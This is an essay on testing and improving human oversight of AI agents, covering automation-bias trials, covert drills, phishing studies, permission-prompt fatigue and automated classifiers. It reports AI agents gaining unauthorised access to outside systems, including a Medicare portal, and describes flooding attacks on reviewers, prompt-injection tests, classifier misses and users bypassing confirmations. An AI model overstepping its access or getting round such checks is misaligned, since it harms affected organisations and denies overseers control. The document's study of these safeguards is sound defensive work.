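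A warning can have the opposite effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases, again with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They may not have become better at judging when to trust ChatGPT, because the traffic light gave them new information about which answers were wrong. We also can't tell from a combined score whether some of them began to reject correct advice. A hospital that wants to adopt the warning should measure separately how often physicians accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

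### A hotline with miscalculated scores

People don't always follow a wrong recommendation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the software marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

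A technical fault then caused the software to show some wrong scores, creating an accidental planted-fault test. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, but 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken marks, so the gap between correctly and mistakenly marked calls must be a little wider than nine points.

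Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. They were often right to investigate the calls scored too low, since social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of those cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

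The study doesn't show exactly how often staff caught wrong scores, because the recalculated score is also a prediction. A family with a low score might still need a visit, so some of the 57% may have been good decisions. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, which limited the damage staff could do by following them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff resisted because they could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, including information that the faulty software had miscounted. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A developer who sees only an agent's one-line request has neither advantage. The researchers couldn't test these explanations with past data, and they note that showing staff false scores for real children would be unethical. A county could instead give staff closed cases with altered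 scores and see whether those who joined after the software arrived follow the wrong scores more often than those who joined before.

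## Unannounced drills and reviews of real incidents

Operators answer permission prompts and medical alerts many times a day, but some procedures apply only in an emergency. An analyst might work for years before she has to report a hijacked agent, cut a system off from the network, or refuse a plausible caller who claims to be the vendor's engineer and asks her to turn off the agent's safeguards. Her logs will contain few or no such cases, so a tester has to create one by running a drill. Unlike a fault planted in routine work, which tests one person's decision, a drill usually tests a chain of actions by several people.

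### Table-top, announced and covert

In a table-top exercise, the people responsible for a procedure talk through an invented emergency together. In an announced drill, they carry out the steps but know beforehand that it is a drill. In a covert test, they have to treat the emergency as real.

| Kind of drill | Example with an AI system | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
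| Table-top exercise | An AI company emails to say that its agent entered the network three months ago | Missing roles, wrong phone numbers, two people who each expect the other to decide | Whether anyone would have read the email |
| Announced drill | Engineers stop an agent that is updating customer records | Whether the stop control works, and how long each step takes | Whether they would notice the problem without a warning |
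| Covert test | A caller with a cloned copy of a manager's voice asks for an agent's administrator rights | Whether staff refuse the request and report it | Why they acted as they did, until someone asks them |

It makes sense to run table-top exercises and announced drills before covert tests. Suppose nobody stopped a misbehaving agent for an hour during a covert test. If the stop control was broken or the duty lead's phone number was out of date, the company has learned little about whether its staff would have acted in time. A table-top exercise could have revealed the outdated number, and an announced drill could have revealed the broken control, without deceiving anyone.

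### From scenario to debriefing

A company's procedure might require an analyst to phone the duty lead within fifteen minutes of an alert about an unknown server. The duty lead might then have ten minutes to stop the agent, and an engineer another thirty to revoke its passwords. A tester could test this procedure covertly by having an agent on a copy of the live system contact a server that the company owns. The alert would look real, but no data would leave the company.

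Before starting, the tester writes down the conditions for stopping the drill. These might include a real incident, a participant in serious distress, or an analyst who is about to shut down a live service or call the police. At least one senior person on the shift should know about the drill and have the authority to end it. Even a simple scenario can cause problems. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a company that sent its staff simulated phishing emails and had to cancel one that imitated a fraudulent request from the chief executive, because it caused confusion inside the company.

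The tester starts the clock when the alert appears and times each step separately. If an analyst opens the alert after 22 minutes and calls the duty lead four minutes later, she may remember calling almost immediately. The alert log and phone records would show that she took 26 minutes, and that most of the delay was in noticing the alert rather than deciding what to do about it.

Teams that never finish a step can distort the results. Suppose ten teams do the drill. Six ring the duty lead, after 5, 7, 8, 12, 13 and 15 minutes, and the other four never ring. The average for the six is ten minutes, which looks comfortably within the limit, but only 60% of the teams complied. The median across all ten is 14 minutes if the teams that never rang are counted as slower than the rest.

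At the debriefing, the tester tells everyone that the emergency was a drill. She should ask what each person knew at each point before she shows them the full timeline, because seeing it may change what they remember. For example, an analyst may not have phoned because he believed a colleague already had.

Drills are better at finding faults than at estimating how often staff will fail. A company might manage ten covert drills in a year. If staff passed all ten, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 26%. Simulated phishing is the main exception, because a company can send thousands of emails at little cost.

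### How little phishing training changed

In a simulated phishing test, an organisation sends its staff a fake malicious email and records who clicks the link or enters a password. Many organisations also use embedded training, in which anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains how to recognise such emails.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one simulated phishing email a month, from a set of ten. The hospital system had randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees in four of the groups were shown different kinds of training if they clicked, while those in the control group saw only an error page.

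Employees in the training groups failed less often, but by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of lure (the story in the email) mattered far more. The table shows five of the ten lures, with a simple average for the four training groups.

| Lure | Control group who clicked | Training groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Shared document for signature | 11.1% | 10.0% |
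| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

If a security team had sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, its failure rate would have fallen from about 31% to 2%, both among trained staff and in the control group, which had no embedded training. Without the control group, the team might have credited the training. A company that wants to know whether training helps staff refuse fake vendor calls should therefore make the same calls to a random group that hasn't had the training.

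Part of the explanation is that each exercise trained few people. Only those who clicked saw the training page, a median of about 10% of staff per exercise, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and users completed only 24% of them. The hospital's compulsory annual course didn't seem to help either, since Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently an employee had completed it and whether they failed.

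Users who completed at least one interactive exercise, in which they answered questions about an example email, had about 19% lower odds of failing later than users who received such exercises but never finished one. Careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues point out that if this were the whole explanation, users who finished a plain page of advice should also have done better than those who didn't, but they did not. This is evidence that the exercises helped, but it isn't conclusive. Users completed 33% of the sessions with a generic page of advice but only 16% of those with the generic interactive exercise, so the people who finished the exercise may have been an unusually conscientious minority.

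Training appeared to do harm in the company that Lain and colleagues studied. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees each received eight simulated phishing emails. Those assigned to embedded training took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, 2,730 times (about 4.6% of the emails sent to them), compared with 2,155 times (about 3.7%) in a control group of about the same size. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of the respondents who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

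The two studies found effects in opposite directions, but both effects were around one or two percentage points. Neither shows that all training fails, since staff in both could close the training page immediately. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, later, smaller work by Lain's group found that trained employees did no better than those who had only been emailed a warning about the consequences of future failures. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

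### Counting reports as well as clicks

In an emergency, one early report of a suspicious email may be more useful than many people deleting it without telling anyone. The company in the Lain study added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and participants reported about 9% of the simulated ones. The rate ranged from 22% among those who used computers for varied office work to 8% among those who mostly used one specialised program, such as shop staff. Reports came in at a steady rate throughout the 15 months.

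About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and that at least one report would very likely arrive within five minutes. The second estimate seems optimistic if only eight people report the email. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is 57% with eight reports (1 − 0.9^8) and 93% with 25.

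The same calculation could help a company decide how many people should receive an alert about an AI agent. But the people who reported the phishing email had each received it separately. If twenty analysts share one screen, each may assume that someone else will report the problem, so adding analysts may do little to raise the chance of a report.

### Two incidents in 2026

Real incidents also test emergency procedures, though nobody chooses the scenario or agrees beforehand what counts as a pass. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This led Anthropic and OpenAI to search their older records for similar cases.

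Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained access to three organisations' systems because test environments that should have been isolated were connected to the internet. The earliest incidents were in April. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, and on Monday 27 July it notified the organisations and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments. It published its account on 30 July.

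Once staff looked, they stopped the tests within a day and sent notices within four days. But the earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It blames a misunderstanding with its partner but doesn't say whether a written procedure required either of them to check the connection, so staff may have broken a rule or followed one that left out the check.

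OpenAI's review found that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare. All times are Australian Eastern.

| Event | Date and time | Time since the previous event |
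|---|---|---|
| Agent gains access | 19 June, 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | – |
| OpenAI's security team has the incident on record | By 12 August | Up to about eight weeks |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 am | Four weeks or more |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35.5 hours |
| The Australian Signals Directorate learns of the incident | 15 September, 5.26 pm | 4 days 3 hours |
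| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 pm | 34 minutes |
| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | About four days |

OpenAI sent its notice 83 days after the access, or 84 counting from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until the next day. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the access to 18 July, but OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also places it in June.

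OpenAI has apologised and accepts that it should have handled its response better. About 94% of the time between the access and the portal's closure passed before it sent its email, which went to an address where members of the public report possible security flaws. A company that measures how fast its staff notify others should therefore count the time until someone who can act has read the message, rather than the time until it is sent.

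Australian staff were also slow to act. Services Australia's security team found the email on Friday afternoon, during what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. Unless Thursday's sweep took place before the email arrived at 2.42 am, it either missed the message or didn't happen. Staff didn't start checking whether the flaw was real until after the weekend. The agency could test this procedure cheaply by having an outsider send a realistic report to the same inbox late one Thursday. A larger failure for the government's inquiry to explain is that, as KBIA reported, Australian security agencies didn't detect the access themselves.

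Anthropic sent notices three days after identifying its incidents, while OpenAI took four weeks or more. OpenAI was slower, but it was searching billions of runs for many kinds of unauthorised behaviour, while Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. OpenAI's figure is also counted from the date by which the Medicare case was on record, and it may have identified the case well before then.

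### Hindsight and selection

Because of hindsight bias, reviewers who know how an incident ended tend to think the people involved should have seen it coming. On 10 September, OpenAI's email was unread in an inbox for public tip-offs. The email's importance may seem obvious to a reviewer who knows that the prime minister announced the incident two weeks later.

Reviewers can reduce this bias by recreating what staff knew at the time. They could mix the email with other messages from that week, hide what happened next, and ask analysts from another agency to rank the messages in the order they would investigate them. If most of the analysts rank the email low, the agency that received it should change how it sorts messages rather than blame the person who handled it.

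Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, which was probably reasonable despite the political reaction. After the incident became public, the deputy prime minister also called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agency's escalation procedure may have had no category for an incident that did little damage but was the first of its kind.

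Rules introduced after an incident can cause the same problem. According to September press reports quoted in the tabled emails, OpenAI's new deadlines were to report incidents publicly within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. OpenAI took about twenty business days to notify Services Australia after it had the incident on record. That comparison is useful for judging the new deadlines, but it can't show that OpenAI's staff broke them, because they weren't in place at the time.

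Selection bias is harder to correct. Reviewers can study only the incidents that somebody found, and the public learns only of those that are disclosed. A search of old records will also mostly turn up cases that everyone else missed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the access to their systems, but this may be weak evidence of how often organisations miss such intrusions. If one of them had detected the access in April and traced it to Anthropic, the incident would have come to light before the July review.

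Companies that never looked for incidents have none to report, so the number of disclosures can't be used to rank companies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. A company can get a fairer picture by also reviewing a random sample of near misses and alerts that staff handled well.

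### The ethics of deceiving staff

Covert tests deceive people who haven't agreed to the particular deception. Both phishing studies used a common compromise, in which employees knew that their employer sometimes sent simulated attacks, but not when. This gives employees notice, but they haven't consented, since they can't decline without leaving the job. The argument for withholding the date is that real attackers give no warning and staff who knew it would behave differently. The employer should at least tell staff which kinds of deception it might use and which it has ruled out.

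Neither organisation debriefed everyone. At the hospital, people in the control group who clicked saw an error page and may never have learned that the email was a test. That probably did little harm, because staff receive many suspicious emails anyway. But an analyst who believes she has let an attacker take over an AI agent needs to be told the same day that it was a drill, as with planted faults.

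Some lures also damage trust more than others. At the hospital, the lure that fooled the most people was about vacation policy, a subject on which employees reasonably expect their employer to be honest. An attacker would be willing to use such a lure, which is a reason to test it, but unless attackers are known to favour a particular story, a company loses little by choosing a less hurtful one of similar difficulty. The score from any single lure is a poor guide to how staff would respond to the next one.

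Ho and colleagues cite research in which employees welcomed phishing tests as a chance to learn, and other research that found stress and fatigue from too many warnings. The favourable views came from people who volunteered to be interviewed, and employees who resented the tests may have been less willing to take part.

Punishing staff for their drill results is the hardest practice to defend, for statistical as well as moral reasons. The hospital assured staff that their results would not affect their employment, and the company in the Lain study promised not to use the data to assess performance. In that study, 9.8% of participants clicked on two or more of the eight emails, but most of them could have been unlucky rather than unusually careless. The company had randomly added warnings to some participants' emails, and if everyone with the same kind of warning had been equally likely to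 click each time, about 8% would still have clicked twice or more.

Punishment also discourages employees from reporting their own mistakes, which is the behaviour an emergency procedure most depends on. Among employees who got no training page, 6% of those who took the dangerous action immediately reported the email, which meant admitting a mistake to the IT department. If a failed test could cost them a bonus, some would probably not report the next real attack.

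A company can learn most of what it needs without naming anyone to managers. An outside tester could hold the names, debrief people privately, and report results only for groups large enough that nobody can guess who failed. This is harder with drills than with phishing tests, because a night shift may have only one analyst, and everyone knows who was working. In that case, the company could combine the results of several drills before reporting them, or publish how long each step took without giving the date.

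## Changing the procedure after a failed test

When operators miss a planted fault or respond slowly in a drill, the test shows that a procedure failed, but rarely why. Suppose developers must refuse any command that deletes data outside the assigned task, and one of them approves a planted command that does so. He may never have heard of the rule, or he may have been unable to follow it because the prompt cut off the folder name. He may have stopped reading carefully by his 180th prompt of the day, or he may have read the whole command and misjudged it. He may also have known the rule and not bothered to follow it.

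### Tracing a failure to its cause

Each of these causes needs a different remedy, and a tester can check for most of them cheaply.

| Cause | How to check for it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was unknown | Ask operators what the rule requires and where to find it | Announce it, and show it at the point where it applies |
| The rule was unworkable | Have an operator follow it to the letter for a morning, and time it | Supply the missing tool, time or authority |
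| The check came too often | Plant similar faults among few prompts and among many | Fewer prompts, or automated review |
| The fault was too hard to judge | Say that one of ten commands is dangerous, and allow plenty of time | A clearer display, training in what to look for, or another reviewer |
| The operator knowingly ignored the rule | Rule out the other causes, then ask about deadlines and rewards | Explain the possible damage, or change whatever makes skipping worthwhile |

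Knowingly neglecting the procedure comes last because it is the easiest cause to assume and the hardest to prove. In interviews before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 regular AI users described accepting output without evaluating it. One did so knowingly and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said it might happen without their realising when they were really busy. The two cases would look the same in a log. An on-screen reminder might help the second user, but it would give the first no new information.

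A failed test can also have several causes at once. Suppose 50 developers each see a planted deletion command and 40 approve it. When the company tells them that one of ten commands is dangerous and gives them plenty of time, 45 of the 50 find it, so the difficulty of recognizing the command probably explains only about five of the misses by itself. The company then shows a random half of the developers 20 prompts a day instead of 200. If that half stops 60% of a new set of planted commands while the other half still stops 20%, the number of prompts was a large part of the problem.

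A primer on the Social Science Research Council's website, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of its actions, having real control over it, and intervening in time. Checking which of these the operator lacked at the time of the failure is another way to look for causes. If any was missing, reminding the operator of the rule is not enough.

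### How a wrong diagnosis wastes a training course

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* shows how much it matters to diagnose a failure correctly. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects in an agent's code. A manager who got this result from her own staff might conclude that they weren't checking the agent's work, and send them on a course about the need to check it.

But the participants had made extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, and had fixed the defect in 43% of those. If the course worked perfectly, they would check the other six as well. At the same success rate, they would fix two or three more defects, raising the share fixed from 39% to 43%. The manager might not notice how little the course had achieved, because everyone would have attended and the share of tasks with an extra check would have risen from 92% to 100%.

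Poorly chosen checks left far more defects unfixed. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks and missed the defect. When they checked a risk relevant to the task, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases (65%). At that rate, they would have fixed about 15 more defects in those 23 tasks, raising the overall fix rate to about 60%. This estimate is optimistic because people who knew what to check were probably better programmers. Still, it suggests that a useful course would teach developers to design a test that could expose a fault, such as the equal charge and refund in the gym task.

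### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

If prompts come too often, the obvious remedy is to show fewer. On his blog, Changkun Ou describes the dominant approach as automatically approving safe actions, which are the majority, and asking people to review only the few dangerous ones. He also mentions users who injected code into Anthropic's desktop app to get around its confirmations, which suggests how far some people will go to avoid prompts.

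Showing fewer prompts can make a system safer even if some dangerous commands no longer trigger one. Suppose a developer is prompted about all 200 of a day's commands and stops 20% of the dangerous ones. The company then limits prompts to the riskiest 20 commands, which include 90% of the dangerous ones. If the developer now stops 60% of the dangerous commands she sees, she stops 54% of them overall (0.9 × 0.6). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model in which reviewers tire to argue similarly that referring too many actions to a person can reduce safety. It also warns of flooding attacks, in which an attacker might trigger dozens of harmless prompts before the dangerous one. A limit on referrals would help to resist such attacks.

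Much depends on which actions the company selects for approval. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to an action's impact. Low-risk browsing might need only a log, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. It also recommends preferring actions that people can undo. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the company may not need a prompt for deletions. Letting each operator choose is riskier, since Yan found that people who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than people who approved every action.

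### Plans in place of single steps

A developer can also approve an agent's plan once instead of approving each step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested this by comparing four strategies with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved.

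Plan-based strategies reduced how often agents took problematic actions, but they did not improve participants' success at intervening as much once such an action was visible. The interviews and comments suggested that people intervened when they could tell that a moment called for their judgement, and that having the controls was not enough. No strategy was best on all the participants' ratings. Forty-eight people is a small sample for comparing four strategies, so Chen and colleagues may have missed modest differences.

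Their result matters for how a company measures success. Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 20 of 100 tasks without plan approval and in 10 of 100 with it, and people stop half of these actions either way. Plan approval halves the number that get through, from 10 to 5, but the catch rate is still 50%. A tester who planted faults and measured only the catch rate would conclude that plan approval had achieved nothing.

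Plans can't cover decisions that arise during the work. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent whose plans they could edit before it started. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. They could hardly have learned this from the plan, because nobody knew beforehand that the agent wouldn't find the price.

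### Clearer displays

In a second study, the same researchers tested three ways to make an agent's completed work easier to check. Twelve people judged answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But several participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart may encourage this.

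In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the old one, which listed the agent's steps with screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
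| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays, and the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers. They were faster with the new display, which would help a reviewer with a long queue, but they were also more confident when they were wrong. One possible reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A company could instead base the ticks on an independent record, such as the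 operating system's list of changed files.

### Making the operator think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a problem before they can accept an AI system's answer. For example, a developer might have to type which systems a command will change before the "approve" button appears. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* suggests studying such steps as a way to reduce overreliance, but doesn't test one. A company that wants to use them for permission prompts should therefore run its own trial, with planted commands and a group of developers who keep the old prompt.

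Forcing steps are only practical if there are few prompts. At 15 seconds each, they would take 50 minutes a day for 200 prompts but five minutes for 20. The right answer also has to vary between commands, or developers will soon type it without reading. Unlike a click, a wrong typed answer shows that the developer misunderstood the command.

### An approved tool in place of a ban

When people break a rule because they can't do their jobs otherwise, the company can offer a permitted way to do the same work. Most of the evidence for this comes from accounts of what happens without one, such as that of the blind software professionals who secretly used AI tools their employers had banned. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes companies that replaced a forbidden shortcut with a permitted alternative. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving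 prompts, but the company considered skipping permission checks too dangerous. One engineer built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person, then dropped it when Claude Code's auto mode appeared.

Vorwerck's article is a set of customer stories that Anthropic published to promote auto mode, and it doesn't report how many engineers stopped bypassing the checks. A company could measure the effect of an approved tool by introducing it in half of its departments first and comparing how often staff in each half use the forbidden one. A drop in network traffic to the forbidden tool might only mean that staff had moved to personal phones, so the company should also run an anonymous survey.

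### Predicting what the operator would allow

Automated review takes some or all of the decisions away from the operator. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to predict people's own decisions. They recruited 205 people in the US and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share with which tools. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

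No participant answered appropriately throughout, and participants shared too much far more often than too little. Wu and colleagues then built a program that predicted each person's choices from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. They tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants.

| Version of the program | Share of requests it decided | Predictions that matched the person's choice |
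|---|---|---|
| No earlier decisions by that person | 100% | 66.9% |
| Earlier decisions from one to four questions | 100% | 77.7% |
| All available earlier decisions | 100% | 85.1% |
| All available earlier decisions, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |

Participants had allowed 69% of these requests, so a program that always answered yes would have done slightly better than the version with no earlier decisions. The full version would have granted 15.2% of the requests people refused. It was also weak on some sensitive data. For payment details, it matched people's choices only 59% of the time, mostly because it refused requests they would have allowed.

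If the program leaves uncertain cases to the user, it would decide about 52 out of 200 requests, with about three mistakes, and the user would still see the other 148 prompts. That reduction may not be enough to prevent fatigue.

A match also shows only that the program made the same choice as the user. If people share too much, a program that learns from them will too. This may be acceptable for someone's own data, but a company that wants to enforce a security rule needs a check based on the rule rather than on its employees' habits.

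### Harm in flagged sessions

Claude Code's auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous and whether it fits what the user asked for. Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real work and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis.

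An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm, from a fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file (0), to irreversible harm to a whole company (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Both percentages count harm rated 7 or more, but manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

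This comparison can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused, because users chose their own mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

Suppose auto mode made no difference, so that in both modes 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions contained serious harm. If 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions involved live systems, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found. These shares are invented, but they show that the users' choices alone could produce the whole gap.

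The selection of sessions adds more doubt. Anthropic doesn't explain what causes a session to be flagged. If blocking a command can cause a flag, false blocks would add harmless sessions to auto mode's total and lower its percentage. Firms with strict data rules were also probably less likely to consent, so the results may not apply to them.

The AI grader may have made mistakes too, and Anthropic doesn't report checking its grades against human grades. If it wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions, most of the 2.4% reported for auto mode would be false positives. If the error rate was the same in both modes, most of the gap between them would remain. But the grader had to judge how explicitly users had asked for each action, and it might have graded sessions differently when they included a user's approvals.

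A randomised trial would assign developers to a mode by chance, and graders who didn't know the mode would judge a random sample of all sessions. If serious harm occurred in 0.1% of manual sessions and 0.04% of auto mode sessions, the trial would need about 30,000 sessions in each mode for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company whose developers run 200 sessions a day would need about 300 working days to collect all 60,000, so such a trial is more realistic for a vendor.

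### Should a machine do the checking?

The main argument for automated review is that software doesn't tire. In Anthropic's planted-command test, auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate stayed flat through long sessions. Automated review can also work when nobody is at the keyboard. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro that ran from 10 pm to 5 am, when a permission prompt would have waited until morning. At Anthropic, the classifier flagged commands that would have killed processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster.

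Another test of auto mode is weaker evidence than it looks. The testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read, and Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against its three tested models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models, so the models themselves must have resisted nearly all of the attacks.

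Automated review also encourages people to let agents do more. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. In the planted-command test, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through as many as people did. That is a wide margin, but a company that greatly expands its use of agents could eventually exceed it.

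One objection is that the same classifier may make the same mistake at every company that uses it, whereas two developers may miss different commands. An attacker who finds a command that the classifier wrongly allows can try it at other companies.

The people who remain responsible also get a harder job. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 89% of those, only about one in 9,000 of the commands it allows is dangerous. A person who reviews those commands is looking for very rare faults that the classifier has already missed. Anthropic's testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier wrongly allowed. After repeated blocks, Claude Code prompts for manual approval, perhaps from someone who hasn't looked at the session for hours. Bainbridge made the same objection to automated plants long ago. Faas and colleagues add that long periods of monitoring can make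 the work monotonous and detached from people's expertise, which could weaken their motivation to do it well.

The research institute Data & Society (2026) argues in a primer that people will always need to oversee AI agents because failure is a normal part of how agents work. That is a good reason to want oversight, but it doesn't show that people can provide it by approving every command. The institute also insists that builders must design workable mechanisms for oversight.

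For routine commands, the evidence favours automated review over the quick approvals it mostly replaces. For the few actions that could do severe damage, a company should also keep a human reviewer, with enough time and regular practice on planted faults. If reviewers still catch very little, the company should limit what the agent can do, because another approval step would add little protection.

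### Testing the new procedure

After changing a procedure, the company should test it again with the same definition of a correct act, the same time limit and the same treatment of doubtful cases. Otherwise, a looser standard could look like an improvement. If the new procedure removes some prompts, the tester should still count the dangerous commands that now run without a prompt.

The faults used in the retest have to be new, because operators may remember the old ones or have heard about them. They also have to be as difficult as the old ones. The tester can prepare two sets of faults at the start, then give half of the operators set A before the change and set B after it, and give the other half the reverse.

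Apollo Research's work on auto mode shows the value of retesting with new faults. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against attacks that Apollo had shared, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. On this set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the strengthened one would miss about 78, including 18 that were caught before. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this result also covers the attacks that Apollo had shared, so it may overstate the improvement against unfamiliar attacks.

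The tester should retest everyone, including those who passed the first time. If every developer has a 50% chance of catching a planted command, about half of those who failed will pass the next test even if nothing has changed. A randomly chosen group that keeps the old procedure for a while gives a fairer comparison. With one planted command per developer, the company would need about 95 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%. A smaller company could combine the results of several rounds, correcting for repeated trials on the same people.

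The tester also needs to measure how much work the remedy adds. Suppose developers used to spend five seconds on each of 200 prompts, or about 17 minutes a day. They now spend a minute on each of 20, which takes 20 minutes, and their catch rate has risen from 20% to 54%. If a dangerous command occurs once every ten working days, each developer stops one more about every 29 working days, for roughly 100 minutes of extra work. That is worthwhile if the damage from a dangerous command takes 40 hours to repair.

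The tester should also count false blocks and new workarounds, measure the time spent waiting for a reviewer, and check that operators aren't taking the extra three minutes from their other security duties.
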